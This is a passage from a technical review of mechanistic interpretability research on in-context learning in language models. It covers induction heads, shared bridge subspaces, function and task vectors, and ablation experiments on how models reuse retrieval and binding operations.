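De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes, simple classifiers that they trained on 2,000 other problems written in digits to predict from the model's activations whether it would answer correctly. The other two measured the model's confidence. They were the average log-probability of its answer and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. Loading did at least as well as both probes. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness, compared with 11.9% for entropy. Entropy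 was clearly better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%), although loading still added information.

They also replaced the numeric circuit's activations directly, to check that the result didn't depend on the approximation in the scores. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model tended to get right the problems where this replacement changed its preference most. Random neurons from the same layers predicted success much less well.

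The prediction is "in advance" only in a limited sense, because the researchers had to run the model on each problem and record its response before they could calculate the loading. They were predicting whether an answer the model had already given was right. They did choose the circuit without looking at any word problems, and they needed no correct answers.

Difficulty could explain part of each correlation. Models have probably seen more arithmetic in English than in Italian, which could increase both overlap and accuracy. Better models may also have more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons, and 13 models are too few to rule this out. Among individual problems, those with three three-digit numbers are harder than those with two two-digit numbers, and the comparison of predictors did not include problem size. Entropy probably captures some of this difficulty, so it is encouraging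 that loading improved predictions beyond entropy alone. Comparing problems of the same size would be a better check.

De Varda and colleagues checked whether the method works only because models are good at digits. They chose new samples in which Llama-3.1-8B got exactly 80% right in every format. In these samples, a circuit from any format predicted success in any other, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. We would expect this if all four formats use the same machinery for arithmetic.

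The result bears only indirectly on retrieval and binding. The circuits contain MLP neurons at the last position and no attention heads, so they capture what the model does with the numbers once it has them. A low loading might even result from a retrieval failure, if attention doesn't bring "forty-four" to the last position in a usable form. Arithmetic in words is also a familiar task in new wording rather than a new task. The study supports the general idea that a model succeeds in a new format when it reuses circuits from an old one, but it doesn't show that these circuits do retrieval or binding.

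Finer measures of similarity don't always predict how well activations transfer between tasks. In Desai and Pendharkar's experiments with cyclic sequences, activations from another task restored more performance when both tasks moved the same number of steps. But a continuous measure of how similarly the two circuits transformed their inputs barely correlated with how well the transfer worked (0.031).

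### How a small model learns to copy anything

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) studied a retrieval operation in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks on sequences of 64 tokens. Each sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice, surrounded by random filler. In training, some of the 64 possible tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long.

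At first, the model learned only which tokens were common. This improved its predictions on the training distribution but not on the new one. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors on both fell abruptly. A one-layer model never made this second improvement.

Song and colleagues measured how the two heads fitted together as this happened. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the early head writes, and $W_{QK}$ determines what the later head matches. As in any induction circuit, the pair can match arbitrary tokens if the product $W=W_{QK}W_{OV}$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Their diagonal score measures how far the entries on the diagonal of $W$ stand out from the rest:

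$$z=\frac{\text{mean of }W_{ii}-\text{mean of all }W_{ij}}{\text{standard deviation of all }W_{ij}}$$

Another score compares the 10 main directions the early head writes to with the 10 main directions the later head reads from. If the columns of $V$ and $U$ hold these directions, the score is the largest singular value of $U^{T}V$. This equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces, so it is 1 if they share a direction.

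Both scores rose sharply at the same time as performance on the new distribution. The early head had learned to attend to the previous token, even in random text, and the later head had learned to match tokens. Neither ability depended on which tokens were common in training, which explains why the two heads together worked on the new distribution.

Timing alone would be weak evidence, but Song and colleagues strengthened it with an experiment that drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool instead of generating new ones. With fewer than about 740 segments in the pool, models failed to generalise within 20,000 steps, although they could memorise small pools and do well on the training distribution. Their attention patterns were very different from those of the models that generalised. Models with the same design can therefore do well in training with or without a general copying operation,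 but only those that have it succeed on new material. This comes close to the ideal test of the premise, but it compares models that have the operation with models that lack it. The ideal test would compare models that share the operation across tasks with models that have separate copies.

### The common bridge representation hypothesis

A large model has many heads that attend to the previous token and many induction heads. Song and colleagues propose that they all communicate through one small subspace, which they call a bridge. In the ideal case, every relevant early head $j$ and later head $k$ satisfies

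$$\mathcal V=\operatorname{span}(W_{OV,j})=\operatorname{span}(W_{QK,k}^{T})$$

The span of $W_{OV,j}$ contains everything the early head can write. The span of $W_{QK,k}^{T}$ contains everything the later head can detect in a key, because any part of the key orthogonal to it adds nothing to the score. If the two spans are the same subspace $\mathcal V$, the later head can read everything the early head writes. If $\mathcal V$ is also the same for every pair, any early head can supply input to any later head.

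This would help explain generalisation. A model could combine an early head and a later head for a new task, even if training never required that pair, because both already use the same format. But the hypothesis is about sharing between heads, and it would have to be extended to cover sharing between tasks.

Song and colleagues tested the hypothesis on several pretrained models, including GPT-2. When they exchanged the $W_{QK}$ matrices of different induction heads, copying got only slightly worse, whereas replacing these matrices with ones from random other heads greatly reduced the probability of the correct token. Exchanging the $W_{OV}$ matrices of the previous-token heads had a similarly mild effect. The heads of each kind are therefore roughly interchangeable, as the hypothesis predicts.

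They then estimated the bridge from the main directions that the induction heads read. Let the columns of $B$ be these directions, 50 of them in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the residual stream's dimensions in the other models. They edited a quarter of all attention heads in one of two ways:

$$\text{keep: } W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}BB^{T}\qquad\qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK}\leftarrow W_{QK}(I-BB^{T})$$

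Accuracy fell slightly after the first edit, which let these heads match only on the bridge, and heavily after the second, which let them match on everything except the bridge. Since the bridge is a small part of the available space, this is strong evidence that copying relies on it. The main results concern exact copying, but Song and colleagues report similar ones for copying words into capitals, the Mary-and-John task, and labelling objects by category.

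The same bridge could therefore serve several retrieval tasks. But since these edits damage an existing model, they show only that the tasks depend on the bridge, not that models generalise because tasks share it.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a case where different tasks share an intermediate result. Gemma-2-27B had to name a capital when given a city in one task, and a telephone calling code when given a university in another. Both tasks seem to require working out the country. The paper patched the output of a small group of heads from a university prompt into a city prompt. The model then favoured the capital of the university's country, not that country's calling code. So the patch carried the country in a form that the other task could use, but the model could already do both tasks.

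### When names become symbols

Song and colleagues also tested whether pretrained models need induction heads more for unfamiliar material. They gave eight models with 7 to 11 billion weights two tasks: the Mary-and-John task, and labeling objects as sports, plants or animals after some examples. In a second version of each task, they replaced the names or labels with arbitrary symbols. They then switched off either the 50 heads that behaved most like induction heads on random tokens or 50 heads chosen at random.

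Removing induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did when the tasks used symbols, but hardly reduced it when they used ordinary names and labels. The premise predicts this pattern because the general operation matters most when the content is new.

Song and colleagues suggest that models use memorised facts for the ordinary versions. This makes sense for the labels, since a model already knows that tennis is a sport. It can't fully explain the names, because only the prompt determines whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". Without the induction heads, other heads may still copy common names well enough but fail on symbols. If so, some of the model's retrieval machinery depends on what is being retrieved, which is evidence against the premise that its operations are fully general.

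Difficulty may also confound the comparison. If models are less certain about symbols, the same damage would change more of their answers. Removing random heads controls for damage in general, but induction heads may be more important than the average head. A better control would remove other heads whose removal hurts performance on the ordinary versions as much as removing induction heads does.

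Song and colleagues showed Llama models with 70 billion weights ten worked solutions before asking them questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also made another version of the test from 12 of these problems, changing the numbers and replacing names and objects with symbols.

| Model | Version | No heads removed | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads | 250 induction heads | 250 random heads |
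|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Original | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | Symbols | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 | Original | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 | Symbols | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Removing induction heads greatly reduced performance on both versions, so the models depended on these heads for ordinary problems too. One likely reason is that a step-by-step solution repeatedly copies earlier numbers. The heads seem to matter here because the task requires copying, whether or not its content is new. This still fits the reuse claim, but it weakens the idea that models use induction heads specifically for unfamiliar material.

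### Heads that take on a new job

A model can have the right heads for a new task and still fail at it. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model must infer that each landmark is followed by its country and then recall "Greece". They trained small transformers on artificial encyclopedia-style entries. Each entry gave several facts about one subject, and the wording before each fact indicated its type.

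The models learned the facts almost perfectly, but scored close to 0% on lists of examples, which lack this wording. After Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned the models on such lists using half of the subjects, the models could also do the task for the other half. Fine-tuning on lists with a few filler words between subject and fact also worked, even though the test had no filler.

To see what had changed, they analysed a simpler version with a single layer of attention heads. In theory, two heads are enough to recall a fact. A relation head finds the word that indicates the type of fact and adds 1 to the score of every answer of that type. A subject head finds the subject and subtracts 1 from every answer that doesn't belong to that subject. When the question is which country the Parthenon is in, "Greece" scores 1. "Italy" scores 0 because it is a country but the wrong one. The year the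 Parthenon was built also scores 0, because it belongs to the Parthenon but isn't a country. The year the Colosseum was built scores −1 because it is the wrong type of answer and belongs to a different subject.

Fine-tuning needs to change little in this design. The subject head must find the last subject in the list, but its mapping from subjects to facts can stay the same. The relation head must attend to the answers in the examples, such as "Canada" and "Italy", instead of a word for the relation. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that, from the ideal starting weights, one or two training steps on each relevant matrix are enough. The proof assumes, among other things, that there are many subjects and that every possible answer occurs during fine-tuning. When they trained a real model with three heads, two of the heads took on these roles and then changed as predicted.

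This is good evidence that a new task can reuse old heads, at least in a tiny model. But the model learned the task through fine-tuning, which changed its weights, so this is not in-context learning. Before fine-tuning, the model had both heads and still failed completely, because the relation head was set up to attend to words that the lists didn't contain. Suitable components are not enough without the right input. Similarly, the four heads in GPT-2 Medium helped only after researchers redirected their attention.

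One comparison comes closer to testing whether better shared heads cause better transfer. The heads of a model pretrained on 256 subjects closely matched the theoretical roles, while those of a model pretrained on 2,048 matched less well. Both models recalled facts perfectly and did the new task perfectly for the subjects used in fine-tuning, but the model with the weaker match did worse on other subjects. However, both models were fine-tuned on 32 subjects, which is an eighth of 256 but only a sixty-fourth of 2,048, so the second model had to generalise from a much smaller share. Starting from different random weights also sometimes led to a different mechanism.

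### Why shared structure could reduce the examples needed

In theory, a model that has learned what a family of tasks has in common should need fewer examples to learn a new one. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*. In their setting, a task is a function that turns an input into a number. The prompt contains $n$ inputs with their correct outputs, and the model must predict the output for another input.

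The main assumption is that the tasks form a simple family. For any desired accuracy $r$, a limited number of representative functions, which Shi and colleagues call anchors, is enough for every task to be within $r$ of at least one anchor. As $r$ shrinks, this number grows no faster than $r^{-d_f}$, where $d_f$ is the intrinsic dimension of the family. For example, $d_f$ is 2 if two numbers are enough to specify a task. The inputs have their own intrinsic dimension, $d_x$. Shi and colleagues also assume that the functions are bounded and smooth, so similar inputs give similar outputs, and $\alpha$ (at most 1) measures how smooth they are. Finally, they assume that the examples contain no errors and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

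The proof constructs a transformer that stores the anchors in its weights. It compares the examples in the prompt with each anchor and predicts a weighted average of the anchors' outputs, with most of the weight on those that fit best. The examples therefore only have to identify the task, because the model already knows what tasks of this kind look like. After training on $\Gamma$ prompts, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

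$$n^{-1/3}+\left(\frac{n^2}{\Gamma}\right)^{2/(q+2)},\qquad q=d_f+\frac{3d_x}{\alpha}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With enough training prompts, the second term becomes negligible, and the first doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs. Learning each task separately typically gives an error of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d_x)}$. With ten-dimensional inputs and $\alpha=1$, this is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many examples, compared with 8 times for the shared approach. Below $d_x=4\alpha$, however, the usual rate for separate learning is better than this bound.

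The large data requirement shifts to training. With $d_f=2$ and the same inputs, $q$ is 32, and halving the second term takes $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) times as many training prompts.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on all such functions and another on a hidden two-dimensional subfamily, with the same settings otherwise. They then tested both on new functions from the subfamily, along with ridge regression, a standard method that fits each function separately:

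| Examples in the prompt | Transformer trained on all functions | Transformer trained on the subfamily | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The numbers are mean squared errors. The experiment is an intervention, since only the training tasks differ, and the effect is large. Difficulty can't explain the effect, because all three methods faced the same test problems. But the experiment changes the structure that the tasks share, not the components that the model uses for them. The theorem proves that a suitable transformer exists and bounds the error of the best-fitting one, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds this solution. Shi and colleagues don't claim to model natural language.

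It also provides little evidence about new kinds of tasks, because the new tasks it tests come from the same family as the training tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) goes slightly further and finds that models trained on tasks from two subspaces can also learn tasks that combine the two, which never occurred in training. These combined tasks still lie within the span of the training tasks.

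### Changing what a model carries over

Researchers can intervene on components more directly by copying only some of a trained model's weights into a new one. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) did this with a small transformer trained on simple artificial sequences. The new model then trained on Haystack, a task of finding an item in a long sequence. It reached 18.8% accuracy when it started with all the old weights and 99.0% when it started with only the attention weights.

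This is some of the best evidence that what a model carries over can determine its success at retrieval. It also suggests why full sharing isn't always good, since the old MLP weights seem to have encoded behaviour that suited only the original task. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that carrying over only the most sharply focused heads can work as well as carrying over all of them. Neither shuffling the weights within each layer nor training a model to have sharper attention accounted for the benefit, so the precise structure of the weights matters. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), where the initial training used patterns from simple simulated grids, resetting the attention weights also harmed later language modelling more than resetting other parts did. All these models had further training on the new task, so the results concern how easily a model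 learns the task, not whether it can do the task from a prompt.

Training a model without a shared operation is difficult. Sahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads, but models learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When the researchers reset induction heads during training, the model formed even more of them.

Reusing a familiar operation can also cause failure. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested prompts where the model should combine pieces of information but tends to copy the closest ending it has seen. In SmolLM2-360M, a training penalty almost stopped ten copying heads from attending to that ending, but the model still favoured the copied answer and never produced the right one. It had no working way to combine the information, so copying was not its only problem. In a larger SmolLM2 model, further training with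 3% synthetic examples of the task reversed the preference for copying.

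## What examples supply beyond retrieval and binding

The premise that models need little beyond retrieval, binding and ordinary language processing is hardest to defend when the answer is nowhere in the prompt. Take a list of opposites:

> hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, open:

Given a list of opposites such as "hot: cold", followed by "open:", a competent model continues with "closed". An induction circuit that matched on the colon would retrieve "cold", "short" or "late". One that matched on "open" would find nothing, because the word has not occurred before. Binding can link "hot" to "cold", but no pair in the list contains "open".

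The model learned in training that "closed" is the opposite of "open". Without the examples, though, nothing indicates that it should give an opposite, since "open:" could just as well precede a translation or a shop's opening hours. On the rival account of in-context learning, examples mainly indicate which already learned task the model should do. If that is right, the model should contain a representation of the task that is separate from the words in the examples, and inserting this representation should make the examples unnecessary. Two groups found such representations in 2023.

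### Extracting and inserting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: late", which no longer demonstrate the task. They replaced the output of one attention head at the last position with its average output over intact antonym prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

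$$P(y\mid \tilde p,\;a:=\bar a^{\,t})-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on intact prompts for task $t$. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and kept the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they kept 10 of the 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

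$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}$$

To insert the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last position of another prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples but vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
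| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only questions that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. For antonyms in GPT-J, the vector alone restored 48.2% of these correct answers. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

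The vector can't contain the answer "closed", because it is an average over prompts about many different words. It also can't produce opposites just by shifting one word's representation to another's, because a shift that turned "hot" into "cold" would move "cold" even further from "hot". Later layers must compute the answer, and inserting the vector near the end of the model, where few layers remain, had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out.

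A simpler possibility is that the vector only makes suitable kinds of answer more likely. When the capitals vector was converted directly into token probabilities, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". An artificial vector built to match the real one on its 100 most probable tokens restored 58.1% for capitals, compared with 83.2% for the real vector, but only 4.8% for antonyms. Knowing the type of answer is evidently a large part of the capitals task, since the country in the question then largely determines which city is correct. Almost any adjective could be an antonym, so the antonym vector must carry some information about the relation itself.

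Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result with whole activations. They gave the model examples followed by an irrelevant question word, so that the activations could not hold the answer to the real question, and saved the activation at the last token in a middle layer. They then gave the model only the real question and replaced the corresponding activation with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and several models, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples.

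Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the examples specify different tasks. They gave LLMs examples that turned verbs into the past tense, but inserted the vector for turning them into the "-ing" form. The LLMs answered with the "-ing" form 95% of the time, even though the later layers could still attend to the examples. So for these simple tasks with one-token answers, the examples seem to affect the answer mainly by producing the vector.

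### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Even if a vector can replace the examples, the model may not normally rely on it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this by ablating heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored each head on how strongly it acted as an induction head on repeated random tokens and on how much it contributed to function vectors. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were related, since the function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

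Ablating induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

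The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads. Researchers select these heads by their effect on tasks with examples, which is nearly the outcome being measured, whereas they select induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and for most of the testing, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. A score based on random tokens also misses heads that copy the meanings of whole words. The main result is an average over 19 tasks, four of which are binding tasks with their answers in the prompt. Induction heads could matter for such tasks without changing the average much.

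Even so, the result is a serious problem for explanations of in-context learning that rely on induction heads alone. It is compatible with what Olsson and colleagues found, because they measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank in larger models.

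The two kinds of head are also linked in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads and lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, which replaces it because it works better for these tasks. This conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never showed much induction.

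Another conjecture is that such heads might do both jobs, with their induction score falling only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot, which is hard to explain if the vectors depend on induction. Neither conjecture has been tested directly. One test would be to suppress induction heads early in training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

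### The heads that carry "add k"

Antonym and capital tasks don't show how precisely a vector can specify a task. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that differ only in the number added. A prompt might contain "5→22" and "40→57", followed by "31→". To answer "48", the model has to infer that the rule is to add 17. Neither 17 nor 48 is in the prompt, and "31→" alone gives no hint of the rule. With five examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 87% of the time for rules from "add 1" to "add 30".

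Hu and colleagues searched for a weighted combination of head outputs that would make the model follow the rule without examples. The search selected 33 of the 1,024 heads. Adding these heads' outputs to prompts without examples gave 85% accuracy. The 33 heads that scored highest on Todd and colleagues' test, which measures each head's individual effect, gave only 31%. Selecting heads this way can therefore miss heads that work well together.

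Most of the 33 heads didn't carry the number to add. Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 of them with each head's average output over all 30 rules, and accuracy was still 79%. The averages would keep information such as "the answer is a number" but not which number to add. In ordinary prompts with five examples, removing the rule from the other three heads cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three from the remaining 30 almost never took it below 86%.

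Each of the three heads represents the number to be added in a six-dimensional subspace. Four dimensions encode the number's last digit through wave-like patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The other two encode its rough size. Earlier work found similar patterns in models doing ordinary addition, which suggests that in-context addition reuses the model's existing way of representing numbers.

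The search used only 25 of the 30 rules, but the combination it found worked equally well on the other five, with 87% accuracy compared with the model's normal 92%. The rules in this family therefore share one set of heads and one numerical code. The experiments don't show whether the same three heads are also used for antonyms or translation.

### From separate examples to one vector

A model has to combine evidence from several examples to form a function vector. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how information moves between the words of a prompt in Gemma 2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital, and naming an athlete's sport.

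In the simplest scheme, information about each example's question moves to its answer, and then from all the answers to the last position. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by cutting all other connections between positions. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. When they restored connections between neighbouring examples (or, for capitalising, between all the example answers), it kept at least 90% on all five tasks with ten examples. So the model first interprets each example using earlier ones, mostly in its lower layers, and then combines the examples in higher layers. The function-vector heads mostly belong to the combining step.

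They then changed what the answers passed to the last position. Substituting information from different but correct examples, such as other countries with their capitals, made no difference, but substituting wrong pairs, such as France with London, destroyed performance on four of the tasks. The final answer therefore depends on the relation rather than the particular words. The exception was the athletes and sports task, which kept more than 90% of its accuracy with wrong pairs. For that task, it seems to be enough that the examples contain athletes and sports.

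Interpreting examples together is particularly useful when some of them are ambiguous. The pair "put: put" fits both the past tense and plain copying. With seven such pairs among ten examples, the full model gave the right past tense 95% of the time, but the simplest scheme did so only 56% of the time, mostly because it copied. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the signal that the clear examples sent to the last position with the one they would have sent if all the examples had been clear, accuracy fell sharply. In the full model, the signal from the clear examples apparently depends on the ambiguous ones and can override them.

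How do the separate contributions combine? *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) presents the conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a version of this in several models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They allowed the last position to attend to only one example and the question, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example $i$. They then fitted

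$$v_{\text{full}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

using the same weights $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts. The fit explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vectors on average, and inserting the fitted vector recovered most of the effect of the real one.

The weights depend partly on attention. The function-vector heads attended most to recent examples in ordinary prompts, but when some examples were ambiguous, they attended more to the clear ones. In one set of past-tense prompts, the three clear examples out of ten received 61% of the attention to examples when the model ran normally, but only 32% when Wang and colleagues prevented the examples from influencing one another. This selection differs from an induction circuit's because the heads attend more to the examples that best identify the task, whether or not those examples resemble the current question.

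### Recognising a task and learning it

Classification is harder for the rival account to explain, because the model has to do two separable things. Given film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", it has to recognise that the answer should be one of these labels (task recognition) and choose the right one (task learning). Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each, mainly in Llama 3 8B. The name "task learning" is slightly misleading, because it means using the link between texts and labels, not changing any weights.

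Each label has an output vector $u_y$ that determines its logit. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in the subspace spanned by the labels' output vectors. Its learning score measures how much of that part separates the right label $y^*$ from the others:

$$\frac{\text{average over } y\neq y^*\text{ of }\;a^{T}(u_{y^*}-u_{y})}{\lVert \text{part of }a\text{ in the label subspace}\rVert}$$

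Ablating the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of learning heads reduced this share by only about 10%, but it reduced accuracy by about 30%. When Yang, Cho and Inoue scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the model could no longer learn which texts went with which label, ablating the learning heads had little effect. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, ablating the recognition heads for the original labels also had little effect.

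Induction heads were mostly associated with recognition. The strongest 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. The paper's explanation is that they help the model identify the possible labels, not choose between them. This is consistent with a head that matches only on the token before each label, since it would attend to every label in the prompt.

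Recognition heads were also much the same across seven datasets, whereas learning heads varied greatly. This is some of the best evidence in this literature for dedicated components, though the learning score may exaggerate the variation. The score divides by the size of the head's contribution, so a head that writes almost nothing to the labels can rank high on one dataset by chance and low on another. Removing the top learning heads clearly reduced accuracy, however, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

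The learning heads may still be doing something close to retrieval and binding. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) studied six classification datasets, mainly in Llama 3 70B. It found that the model encodes each text at the token just before its label, copies that encoding into the label's position, and then searches for labels whose stored texts resemble the new one. The copying heads behaved almost identically when the label was wrong, and they also copied earlier tokens forward elsewhere in the text, as we would expect of a general binding operation. But the search uses a subspace that depends on the task, so a model could apply the same procedure to film reviews and news topics through different directions or even different heads.

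The evidence from Gemma suggests the opposite. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or queries that direct attention to the example answers with ones from other correct prompts for the same task, accuracy hardly changed, so the heads were not choosing examples that resembled the question. The tasks probably explain the difference, because finding other complaints helps a model classify a complaint, whereas finding the example about Chile doesn't help it much to name the capital of Peru.

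### Two algorithms for the same prompts

In small trained models, inferring a rule from the prompt and recognising a stored one can be distinct mechanisms, even when they do the same job. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of $K$ tables, which give the probability of every next symbol for each current symbol. The model can predict well by counting what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, or by recognising which table generated the sequence and recalling that table from its weights. Counting also works for new tables, while recognising a stored table gives good predictions from less of the sequence.

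For counting, the models used an induction circuit. For recognition, the first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second layer's attention averaged these encodings over the whole sequence, and an MLP block combined the average with the current symbol:

$$\varphi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi=\psi(s_n,\varphi)$$

Here $s_i$ is the symbol at position $i$, $\lambda$ is the encoding of a pair, $\varphi$ is the task vector, and $\psi$ turns $\varphi$ into predictions $\hat\pi$. When Gibson and colleagues moved $\varphi$ from a sequence generated by table B into one generated by table A, the model's predictions followed table B. No step in this circuit searches for earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

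The circuit a model learned depended on the number of tables it was trained on. With fewer than about 94, it learned to recognise those tables and failed on new ones. With more, it first formed an induction circuit, but with enough further training it could switch to recognition and lose its ability to generalise. Gibson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this switch no longer happens once there are around 7,000 tables, when the model can no longer store them all.

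The lower threshold depends on how quickly the model learns the circuits relative to each other. Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and supplying the identity of the table during training, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. A model may therefore recognise old tasks simply because it learned to do that first.

A task vector can do more than pick out a stored task. Gibson and colleagues found that, in a simplified model that could not form an induction circuit, a large enough task vector also supported nearly optimal predictions for new tables, provided that training had included enough different tables. With ten symbols, the vector needed about 100 numbers, one for each pair of symbols. A vector of that size can encode the new table itself rather than identify an old one. The "add k" vectors may be similar, since they use a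 numerical code that also works for rules outside the search, although Llama's training data surely included addition with all these numbers.

### Which parts are dedicated machinery?

Most heads that write function vectors serve multiple tasks and task families. Todd and colleagues formed vectors for more than 40 tasks from the same small set of heads in each model, and the vectors worked reasonably well on the 34 tasks outside their main six. But the usual method for selecting heads did poorly on addition, and the heads that choose between labels vary by dataset. A model probably has a core of function-vector heads shared across tasks, and others that matter mainly for some families.

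What those heads write is particular to a task. An antonym vector is useless for translation, so as a representation it is dedicated. But some vectors seem to have reusable parts. Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by combining three others:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{first, capital}}+v_{\text{last, copy}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

In GPT-J, this vector gave 60% accuracy without examples, compared with 32% for ten ordinary examples. One part of the vector seems to determine which word to select, and another part what to do with it. But the method was far from general. The corresponding vector for the opposite of the last word scored 7%, compared with 25% with examples.

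The knowledge that a vector activates is also specific to the task. Knowing that "open" and "closed" are opposites doesn't help a model name capitals. But this knowledge isn't dedicated to in-context learning, because a model needs it to predict ordinary text, and the antonym vector can activate it in ordinary sentences. The reuse claim allows for such knowledge, but it leaves out the step that identifies the task. That step is general, though it is not obviously retrieval or binding.

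### Is assembling the vector a kind of retrieval?

A defender of the reuse claim can reply that this process is still binding and retrieval. The position of each example's answer gathers information about its question, much as binding stores an item with its value. Heads at the end of the prompt then find these positions and copy their contents forward. Bakalova and colleagues note that the heads may find the answers by matching on the separator before each one, as an induction head does. Wang and colleagues similarly treat attending selectively to examples and adding up their vectors as parts of one process.

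This reply works for how information moves. If retrieval includes matching on a separator and copying an abstract property, then models assemble function vectors partly by retrieval, which gives some support to the premise that tasks share operations.

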